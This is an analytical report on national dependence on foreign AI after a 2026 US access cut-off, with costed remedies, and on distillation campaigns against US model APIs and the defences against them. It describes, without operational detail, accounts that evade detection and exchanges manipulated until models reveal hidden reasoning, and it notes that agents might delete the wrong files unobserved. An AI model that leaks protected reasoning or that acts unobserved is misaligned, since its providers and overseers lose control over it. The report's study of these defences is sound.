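Foreign governments had no say in the June order against Anthropic and nobody to appeal to. Three days later, several of their leaders met President Trump at the G7 summit in Evian, France. At a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, President Macron said that sudden American shutdowns would hurt American AI companies as well as the foreign economies that rely on them, National Law Review reports. He thought it "a good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of the strongest models, but called their reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he also promised more French funding for AI in case cooperation between democracies broke down.

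On the eve of the summit, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added (Los Angeles Times, *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence*, 2026). He compared AI to the financial system before the 2008 crisis and recommended "redundancy and diversity" (Dayanc, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*, 2026).

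Other leaders mainly wanted access. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, said all democratic nations should have such models to defend their critical systems against cyberattacks, as Business Standard's *At G7 Summit, PM Modi says access to AI must be broad* reports. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in both Europe's and America's interest for Europeans to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly, according to CNA's *In US, EU mutual interest for Europe to use best AI models*. Two weeks earlier, her Commission had published a plan to rely less on American technology. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, expects the G7 countries to keep pursuing both cooperation and independence. The two aims are fairly compatible, since a country can want the best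 models now and also want to be able to manage without them.

The strongest language came from the French parliament, where Paul Midy, a deputy from Macron's party, compared the situation to a nuclear deterrent that worked only with Trump's permission. He said France should make the kind of commitment de Gaulle made to the bomb in 1958. Roland Lescure, the finance minister, found the comparison apt, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, *Accès à Fable 5*. The comparison is better as a description of the risk than as a plan, because an old warhead still deters an enemy who has a newer one, while a national model would need replacing every year or so to stay useful for cyber defence.

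Opinion in the Gulf was more divided. In May the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, had said his country was "all in on American tech" and wasn't hedging (The National, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, 2026). Days after the order, the Dubai consultant Ayub (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's shock suspension of new AI tools is a wake-up call* that the defining issue of the next decade might be access to AI, not its capability. An opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint argued that American control was moving from chips to the models themselves.

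### Four kinds of dependence

A country that relies on foreign AI can lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did. The same can happen with chips. Saudi Arabia buys its advanced chips under a licence that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

A country may also get a weaker version of a model than others do. After 26 June, approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again to defend their networks while comparable foreign ones waited. This matters most in security work, where a bank's attackers could have a better model than its defenders.

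The supplier also sets prices and terms. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned in August that Europe risked paying a high price for American or Chinese AI while its skilled workers left, according to The National (2026). Europe's dependence extends well beyond AI, since it imports more than 80 per cent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026).

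The terms can extend to who owns a company. A US rule of July 2026 lets G42, the UAE's main AI company, and its cloud division Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they must have become American companies or obtained new approval. The rule doesn't specify what becoming American would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) found that experts on export controls had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether to take it seriously.

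Finally, data can become subject to foreign law. Canada's government wrote in its AI strategy, published in June, that Canadian companies store sensitive data in foreign jurisdictions and that government operations rely on infrastructure the country doesn't own (quoted in AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used*, 2026). Moving the data to domestic servers doesn't necessarily solve this, because under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 American authorities can demand data that an American company controls even if it is stored abroad.

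### What each remedy fixes

Governments usually consider buying chips, inviting an American company to build a data centre, training a national model, or downloading open weights. Each reduces some kinds of dependence but not others.

| | Local chips | Local data centre run by a US company | National model | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut-off | Mostly; installed chips keep running, but replacements may not come | No | Yes, on chips the country controls | Yes, on chips the country controls |
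| Weaker version than others get | No | No | No; it will usually trail the best American models | Partly; everyone gets the same file, but the best models aren't available |
| Price and terms set abroad | Partly; the next chips still come from a foreign seller | No | Partly, at a high cost | Mostly; the file is free or cheap, and hardware still costs money |
| Data under foreign law | Yes, if a local organisation runs them | No | Yes, if it runs at home | Yes, if it runs at home |

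An American-run data centre does least to reduce dependence. It can bring jobs and faster connections, but the operator still has to obey the US government. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in *The new non-alignment* (2026) that a government with legal authority over the company that owns a model has authority over the model, wherever it runs. Construction also depends on American politics. On 20 November Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

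A local site can also be easier for a regional enemy to hit. Strikes during the war with Iran damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE in March, and in September Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. A large cloud company can move its customers' work to another country, but a government that runs its own servers has to arrange that itself. Estonia has done so since 2019 by keeping copies of core government databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian permission. EnterpriseAM reports that the Gulf states have discussed similar "digital embassies" but haven't set one up.

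A national model protects a country from a cut-off only if the country can run it on its own chips. Many such models also aren't entirely national. The UAE built its K2 Think model on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base too, according to National Law Review. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme for relying on parts that others had trained. Alibaba can't take back a file that Singapore already has, but in a cut-off Singapore may have to build the next version of its model on something else.

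Local control is easiest to justify for secret work. Lescure told parliament that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace the American data company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, and that France should depend only on itself in areas such as defence (Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne* (2026)).

### What governments are buying

The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) came out nine days before the order. It combines two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, with plans for open-source software and energy. The Commission also wants to bar cloud companies from some work if they fail new sovereignty criteria, according to *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026).

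The headline sums are €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "AI gigafactories" (very large computing sites for developing AI). Another €2 billion would support open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes these sums as mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise, much of it from private investors. The main public source would be a European Competitiveness Fund in the next long-term EU budget, according to Agence Europe.

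France added €650 million to its state investment plan, France 2030, within days of the cut-off. It has attracted far more private money. The Japanese investment company SoftBank plans to spend up to €75 billion on data centres with five gigawatts of capacity, and companies pledged €93 billion at a French investment summit before the G7. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that Macron doesn't control most of this money.

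SoftBank's total probably doesn't cover the chips either. It comes to about €15 billion per gigawatt, which by Epoch AI's figures pays for little more than the building, power supply and cooling. Computing hardware for all five gigawatts could cost $150 billion more, and most of that would go to foreign chip companies.

Canada is planning a large public supercomputer and wants to develop key abilities at home or with allies. The Canadian and German governments backed Canadian company Cohere's purchase of the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Investors value the combined company at about $20 billion, according to Outlook India's *Mark Carney Warns Foreign AI Dependence Puts Canada's Sovereignty At Risk*. India's cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees, then $1.25 billion, for its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Gulf state funds put over $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025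 alone, according to the Atlantic Council.

American companies are spending far more than the EU. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimates that Nvidia receives 40 per cent of the major cloud providers' capital spending, The National reports. Most of those providers are American. Nvidia's revenue was nearly $120 billion in the quarter that ended in October. If the providers accounted for half of it, which is a guess, they were investing about $150 billion a quarter, or $600 billion a year. The whole EU package is smaller than that and is spread over several years. At Epoch AI's total of about $44 billion per gigawatt including chips, the EU's €200 billion for data centres would buy roughly five gigawatts by 2036, as much as the UAE and its American partners plan for a single campus in Abu Dhabi.

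The gap is similar for model developers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round in February 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. That is about forty times France's extra €650 million. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, co-led the round. Buying a share of an American developer gives the UAE some of the profits, but it wouldn't have kept Fable 5 switched on in June.

### Downloaded weights as the cheap route

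A government that downloads a strong open-weight model gets most of the protection for a tiny fraction of these sums. Three servers with eight H200s each have barely enough memory to hold Kimi K3. The chips cost about $27,000 each, and with the rest of the equipment the three servers would cost around $900,000. France's extra €650 million could pay for more than 700 such sets, though France would still need people to run them.

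Many developers have already chosen Chinese models. In mid-2026 these models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen family has had more than a billion downloads and is the base for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. National Law Review gives both figures, and reports that more than a third of the national AI projects that start from an open model use a US one.

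The OpenRouter figure overstates how popular Chinese models are because it leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also doesn't measure ownership. Most OpenRouter users call a copy hosted on someone else's machines, so they could lose access like any other API customer, although they could switch hosts or run the model themselves. The Hugging Face figure is closer to a measure of ownership, since making a derivative means working with the weights, but it counts a weekend experiment and a ministry's assistant equally.

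American companies like these models for much the same reasons. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting them because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

A country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using that model, but it may not get the weights of later ones. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, so people who had downloaded older Qwen models could keep using those but had to send requests to Alibaba to use the new one. Beijing could also tell Chinese developers to stop publishing weights, since they already have to register their models with the state before release. A country that relies on Chinese open models is therefore safe from a sudden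 shutdown, but its models could gradually fall behind newer ones, which would at least give it time to look for an alternative.

### What an eighteen-day cut-off costs

Suppose a firm gains $100,000 a day from using a foreign model, and a substitute would preserve 80 per cent of that gain. The firm loses $20,000 for each day it has to use the substitute, or $360,000 over eighteen days. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which assumptions matter most.

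| What happens | Loss |
|---|---|
| 18 days; a substitute that keeps 95% is ready at once | $90,000 |
| 18 days; a substitute that keeps 80% is ready at once | $360,000 |
| 18 days; five days with nothing, then a substitute that keeps 80% | $760,000 |
| 18 days; no substitute | $1,800,000 |
| 180 days; a substitute that keeps 80% is ready at once | $3,600,000 |

Having the substitute ready saves $400,000 compared with taking five days to find and install one. The cheapest way to be ready is probably to keep an account with a second supplier and test it regularly. If the staff time costs $50,000 a year, this pays for itself when cut-offs happen more than once every eight years. *The real AI risk for UAE firms may be losing access*, an opinion article in Gulf News, recommends that companies keep their own procedures in software that is separate from any one model. Switching models then only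 requires changing a setting, which could reduce the five days to hours.

Owning the standby costs more. Three servers costing $900,000 in total come to about $230,000 a year over four years. Electricity might add $30,000 a year and part of an engineer's time $140,000, bringing the total to $400,000 a year. If the firm could otherwise find a substitute in five days, owning the servers would break even only if it were cut off once a year. If it could find no substitute, the servers would save $1.44 million per cut-off and would break even with one every three and a half years.

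The firm could also wait and rent 24 H200s when it needed them. At November's median price of $4.61 per chip per hour, eighteen days would cost about $48,000. But other customers would be trying to rent at the same time, and an American provider might be under the same order as the model's developer.

A second supplier would have been enough in June, when Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's models kept working. For an ordinary firm, the risk of a short outage doesn't justify much spending on ownership. Ownership is easier to justify for a hospital or a power company, where the damage isn't mainly lost income, and for an office that needs its own servers anyway to keep files private, because a standby adds almost nothing to its costs.

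None of this accounts for the cost of a long cut-off, which would leave a country's companies competing for months or years against rivals using better models. Governments that spend billions on national AI are mostly insuring against that.

### Whether partial independence is worth having

The usual objection to national ownership is that most states can't achieve it. Stanford's AI Index credits American organisations with 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones with 35, while no other country had more than eight. National Law Review concludes that there is no third option beyond the US and China, and describes France's Mistral as the only developer elsewhere that people consistently call near the frontier. Chips are an even harder problem. In Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, says a country that refused American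 AI chips would end up with "no AI chips", because China can't supply them. Nvidia alone accounts for 81 per cent of data-centre chip revenue.

The UAE shows that money doesn't end dependence on foreign chips. It has some of the world's largest investment funds and plenty of energy, but its best AI company may still have to become American to keep buying chips freely.

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that partial ownership is worth paying for. Eric Leandri, who runs the Emirati company Aleria, says the UAE needs sovereign AI for only about 30 per cent of its work, but that this part is the most critical (The National). Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that sovereignty is "a spectrum of growing autonomy". On this view, the mix of rented and owned models that would suit a careful tax office would also suit a country.

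Partial ownership also gives a country more bargaining power. With an 80 per cent substitute, the firm in the illustration loses a fifth as much as it would with none, so a threat to cut it off gives much less leverage. Lescure thought the June order could even backfire on the United States, because it led companies everywhere, including American ones, to learn to do without Mythos.

Small countries could share the cost. Canada's strategy proposes that democracies pool their research, talent, computing power and purchasing, and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the G7 lunch that its members should aim to make the second most capable AI as well as the best. A partner might later leave, but if the countries trained a model together and each government kept a copy of the weights, the one that left would lose access only to later versions.

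The case for national ownership is weakest for cyber defence, where a model that is 80 per cent as good may miss a vulnerability that an attacker's better model finds. Europe and India can't soon build a model as strong as Mythos 5, so they will need American permission to use one for that work, however many data centres they own. Modi asked for that permission in Evian, and the leaders there discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement that might provide it.

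## Whether an API can keep a model's abilities from being copied

API customers never receive a model's weights, but they can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. If distillation copied a strong model quickly and completely, keeping chips and weights at home would protect very little. The evidence American developers published in 2026 leaves little doubt that Chinese companies have collected answers on a huge scale, but it is much less clear how much this helped them.

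### How a supplier guards an API

Developers first try to keep the wrong customers out. OpenAI, for example, blocks direct access from mainland China. A company based elsewhere may still be Chinese-owned, so Anthropic also refuses Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and that it has tightened verification in all three.

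Monitoring is harder because a distiller's request usually looks harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which a consultant might well send. Distillers can be recognized when they send tens of thousands of variations through hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect such patterns.

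A supplier can also reveal less in each answer. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student learns to match all those probabilities, which carry much more information than the token the teacher picked. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers can't do this through an API, because it doesn't expose the information this requires. They have to train on the text it returns instead.

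An API can also withhold the most instructive part of a model's output, its reasoning. Models now reason at length before they answer, and this chain of thought can contain information that the final answer omits. OpenAI shows users a summary of it. Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped.

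The strongest models come with stricter terms. In September OpenAI rated its new model Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the first model to reach that level under the company's framework, and limited access to its most powerful cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests in one cyber test, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI designed these limits to prevent attacks, but they also make copying harder, because nobody can train on answers the model doesn't give.

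### Chinese-owned customers outside China

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. Both suppliers confirmed the sales, which were legal. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explains that US controls restrict named places and named companies, and that a unit registered in Singapore formally counts as a Singaporean business.

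| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers in mainland China | No commercial access | Blocks direct access | Sells in markets that include Singapore and Hong Kong |
| Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Refuses them | Accepts some, in places where it can enforce its safeguards | Accepts them in the markets it serves |
| Training a rival model on the answers | Forbids it without permission | Forbids it, with exceptions | Forbids it |

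OpenAI told the newspaper that nationality alone shouldn't decide access. Alibaba's case gives this some support. In June OpenAI noticed suspected distillation by Alibaba-linked users, suspended their API access and reported them to the US government. Anthropic had refused Alibaba as a customer, but says people linked to the company gained access anyway through about 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic had to find those accounts one network at a time, whereas a declared customer is easy to identify and suspend.

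A ban still makes copying more expensive and riskier. OpenAI hasn't said how much the Alibaba-linked users took before the suspension, so outsiders can't tell which company's rule allowed less copying. Chris McGuire, the former national security official, wants the government to keep Chinese firms from using the most advanced models, wherever they log in. That would end the open sales in Singapore but wouldn't affect the fake accounts.

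### The campaigns

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that three Chinese developers had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
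| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

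The Alibaba campaign was later and larger. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that it produced 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Spread over 25,000 accounts, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer who works with Claude all day could easily send as many, which helps explain why a limit on each account's use wouldn't have caught the campaign.

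Other developers report the same thing. Lawfare notes that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

The US government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

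The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't measure how much the companies' models improved. Some of the details also look careless. The advisory lists twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but they can't have helped to build the original R1, which came out early that year. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download.

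The agencies claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown and Kimi K3's release in July, Moonshot had at most about five weeks to collect the data and could have used it only in the last stages of training. If the claim is right, some of a leading model's abilities reached a downloadable rival within weeks.

Chinese researchers have also described distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which The Straits Times published in November. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen. At the Alibaba campaign's rate, 28 accounts could gather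 5,000 answers in a week, and a system that looks for high volume would not detect them.

### The grey market

Much of the traffic comes from people who just want to use the models. Uren reports that Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists can't buy Claude directly, so they buy access from resellers, often at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Resellers set up accounts in bulk, some with false identities, and their proxy services hide where the requests come from. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' questions and the models' answers to model developers.

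A developer that buys such records needs no account of its own, so an API provider can't stop it directly by blocking suspicious accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also regards purchased conversations as the harder route to block. The questions come from thousands of people doing real work, so they look less like a campaign than questions a developer writes to copy a model do. They may also make better training data for ordinary tasks.

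Some of the resale doesn't involve copying. Anthropic says that questions to Moonshot's Kimi models were sometimes forwarded to Claude, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. One of them, it says, was linked to the Chinese military and sought analysis of surveillance footage. A supplier that can't tell who is asking loses some control over how its model is used, as well as over copying.

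### What a student learns from the answers

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes the experiment closest to the real problem. OpenAI trained two versions of one student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from what a normal user sees (the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use), while the other learned from the exact reasoning.

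After the first round of training, the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. Both students then went through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it performs tasks. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that afterward the student that saw the exact reasoning stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and fell behind with less.

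OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of attack skills. That conclusion is fair for an attacker who can afford to run the student model at length. But the result also suggests that a distiller with only the visible answers can make up much of the difference with further training. A supplier can't hide those answers because customers pay for them.

Academic researchers have tested whether a supplier can make its answers less useful as training data. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a contest between a teacher model and a student model trained on its answers. The teacher may alter its answers as long as they stay close to what it would normally write. The student may then give some answers more weight than others in training.

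Let *v* be how much an answer would help the student. The student does best by multiplying each answer's weight by e^(*ηv*), where *η* reflects how selective it can be. With *η* = 1, an answer with *v* = 2 counts about seven times as much as one with *v* = 0. The teacher does best by multiplying each answer's probability by e^(−*λv*), where *λ* reflects how far it may depart from its normal answers. The teacher therefore suppresses the answers that would help the student most, and honest customers probably want many of those too.

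Earlier tests of such defences assumed a student model that trains on every answer equally. When Allouah and colleagues let the student give some answers more weight than others, its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems rose by roughly 50 per cent against the leading defences, so a student that had got 40 per cent of the problems right would now get about 60 per cent. Their student only reweighted answers it already had, so one that could also get answers to new questions would presumably do at least as well.

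They also trained student models on the reasoning summaries that commercial models display, and found that even students with no special strategy improved. Showing summaries instead of the full reasoning therefore makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it.

Other experiments are somewhat more encouraging for defenders. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a model first reasons properly and then rewrites its reasoning to make it less useful for training. Student models trained on the rewritten reasoning did worse, including those that were already fairly capable. Simply telling the teacher model to write unhelpful reasoning left students within 3 per cent of their normal accuracy. But Allouah and colleagues found that a rewriting defence can seriously lower the quality of the reasoning.

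Most of these tests are small. The teacher in *DistillGuard* (2026) has 14 billion weights, and the one in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which asks the teacher to write in a style that students learn from badly, has 12 billion, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Several of the tests use school or competition mathematics, but the Chinese campaigns mostly went after coding and agents that carry out long tasks. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) adds that any judgment of a defence depends on how many questions the attacker can ask and how varied they are. A defence that works against a student with 200 problems may fail against one with 16 million exchanges.

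### What copying cannot supply

Lambert tried to estimate how useful 16 million exchanges would be for training. He guesses that each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens in the equivalent stage of its training. He therefore thinks the data could have improved the later training of both companies' models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made almost no difference.

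The distiller still has to train an existing base model on these data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the American developers' industry body, says that the student's abilities depend partly on the number of answers and the computing power available to train it. Distillation doesn't remove the need for the first and largest stage of training. It also gives only limited help with reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts at a task rather than another model's, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. A distiller can use the stronger model as a grader, which Anthropic believes DeepSeek was doing, but it needs its own chips for the rest.

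Lambert writes in the blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that answers from leading models are a very good start for a model that can't yet reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert adds that training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, says it has decided not to distil. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that it wouldn't rely on distillation even if it fell behind for a while. Zhu Wenjia, who leads the later stages of training there, gave the reasons in a 3 December speech, published in ITHome's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). Zhu said that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly makes a model much better, but that the team then can't tell whether its own earlier training was any good and never learns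 how to build a strong model by itself. Zhu also expects future models to reason in forms that people can't easily read, which would make copied reasoning less useful.

ByteDance has an interest in presenting its models as its own work, and Zhu admitted that they remain clearly behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Still, he confirmed that distillation gives quick gains, which is awkward for a company to admit if it is losing to rivals that use it.

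Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also argues, but it can sometimes do more. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet, which he believes learned largely from the bigger Claude Opus, was once ahead of the released Opus. A developer that distills a competitor's model could briefly overtake it if the competitor were slow to release its next one. But the competitor has usually started training that next model already, and can train it on the outputs of internal versions that no customer sees.

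### The Chinese reply

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete, Reuters reports. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but doesn't tell companies to distil American models. An American official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

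The defence is right about distillation as a technique. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Companies also train on the output of other companies' models. The American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert says that all training on another model's output is arguably distillation.

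Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from a model that its developer had published, while the Chinese companies are accused of breaking their suppliers' terms and using false accounts to hide it. That difference matters, but the alleged conduct is closer to breach of contract than to burglary. LawAI argues that "theft" misdescribes distillation, because the distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems or download the model.

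The US government has so far done less about distillation than it has threatened to do. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. In June, according to Uren, the administration had held back from listing more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it still hadn't listed anyone over distillation. Beijing has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. For now, preventing distillation is mostly left to the developers.

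### The defences of autumn 2026

By the summer, distillers had found ways to make models repeat reasoning that the supplier meant to hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such campaign, which began in early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model until it output the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

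Both companies have since changed their APIs. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude's encrypted reasoning now works only with the exact conversation that produced it. If a customer has altered an earlier message, the API returns an error or, if the customer chooses, drops the reasoning. The rule covers new accounts on several models and every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On the newest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to look for extraction attempts, bans or caps persistent abusers, and bills them for the requests it blocks.

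Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI tested its own changes with automated attackers that adapted to the model's replies. The attackers' success rate in recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, it fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. If every attempt had the average chance of success, an attacker would now need about 500 tries to recover a piece of earlier reasoning, up from about two, and might lose the account long before that.

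These are large improvements, but Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. On Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens, a 90 per cent cut would leave 15 to 40 billion, about as much as Olmo 3's entire dataset for that stage, while a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion. Both companies have concentrated on protecting hidden reasoning, and visible answers remain available to anyone who can open an account or buy somebody else's records.

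These safeguards also cause problems for honest users. Many agents shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts, and Anthropic's check now treats that as tampering. Their developers have to change their software or let the API drop the reasoning, which can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the classifier's false-positive rate as under 0.1 per cent. If that is a rate per request, a company whose agents send 10,000 requests a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked each day. Axios reports that Astra's wider safeguards can also stop a legitimate task halfway when it runs through the API.

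In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the software developer O'Shei (2026) objects to hiding the reasoning at all. Customers pay for those tokens, and the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If nobody can read it, the agent may delete the wrong files before anyone notices. The objection is serious for companies that leave agents to work alone, and giving them a summary of the reasoning only partly answers it.

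The security agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, which is more troubling. A customer wrongly classed as a distiller would get slightly worse code or analysis and might never learn why, whereas a customer who gets an error can complain. A foreign hospital or bank has good reason to avoid a supplier that may do this. The altered answers also cost the supplier more to produce. Allouah and colleagues found that the leading defence of this kind took about 2.9 times as long to generate answers, and that their own took about 1.6 times as long.

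Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from these networks. Selling access was supposed to earn that kind of revenue, though much of it would have come from customers the policy was meant to exclude.

### How much the leak matters for the policy

Distillation weakens the policy most where a copied ability is dangerous. A student model doesn't automatically inherit the teacher's safeguards, and many Chinese developers publish their weights. Anthropic says that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) extracted cyber skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. US government testers judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, able to build complete exploits. Once those weights are public, an API licence for the original model no longer protects anyone from misuse of the copy.

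The other ways of exporting AI would allow as much copying or more. Full-stack exports include the same API services, and giving a customer the weights lets it copy the whole model at once. Licensing foreign access could slow the copying, but Uren points out that the June order would have stopped Chinese distillation only because it stopped everyone. A developer could also offer its best models only inside its own products, but Lambert doesn't expect any leading company to give up its API, and a determined customer could still save the models' answers.

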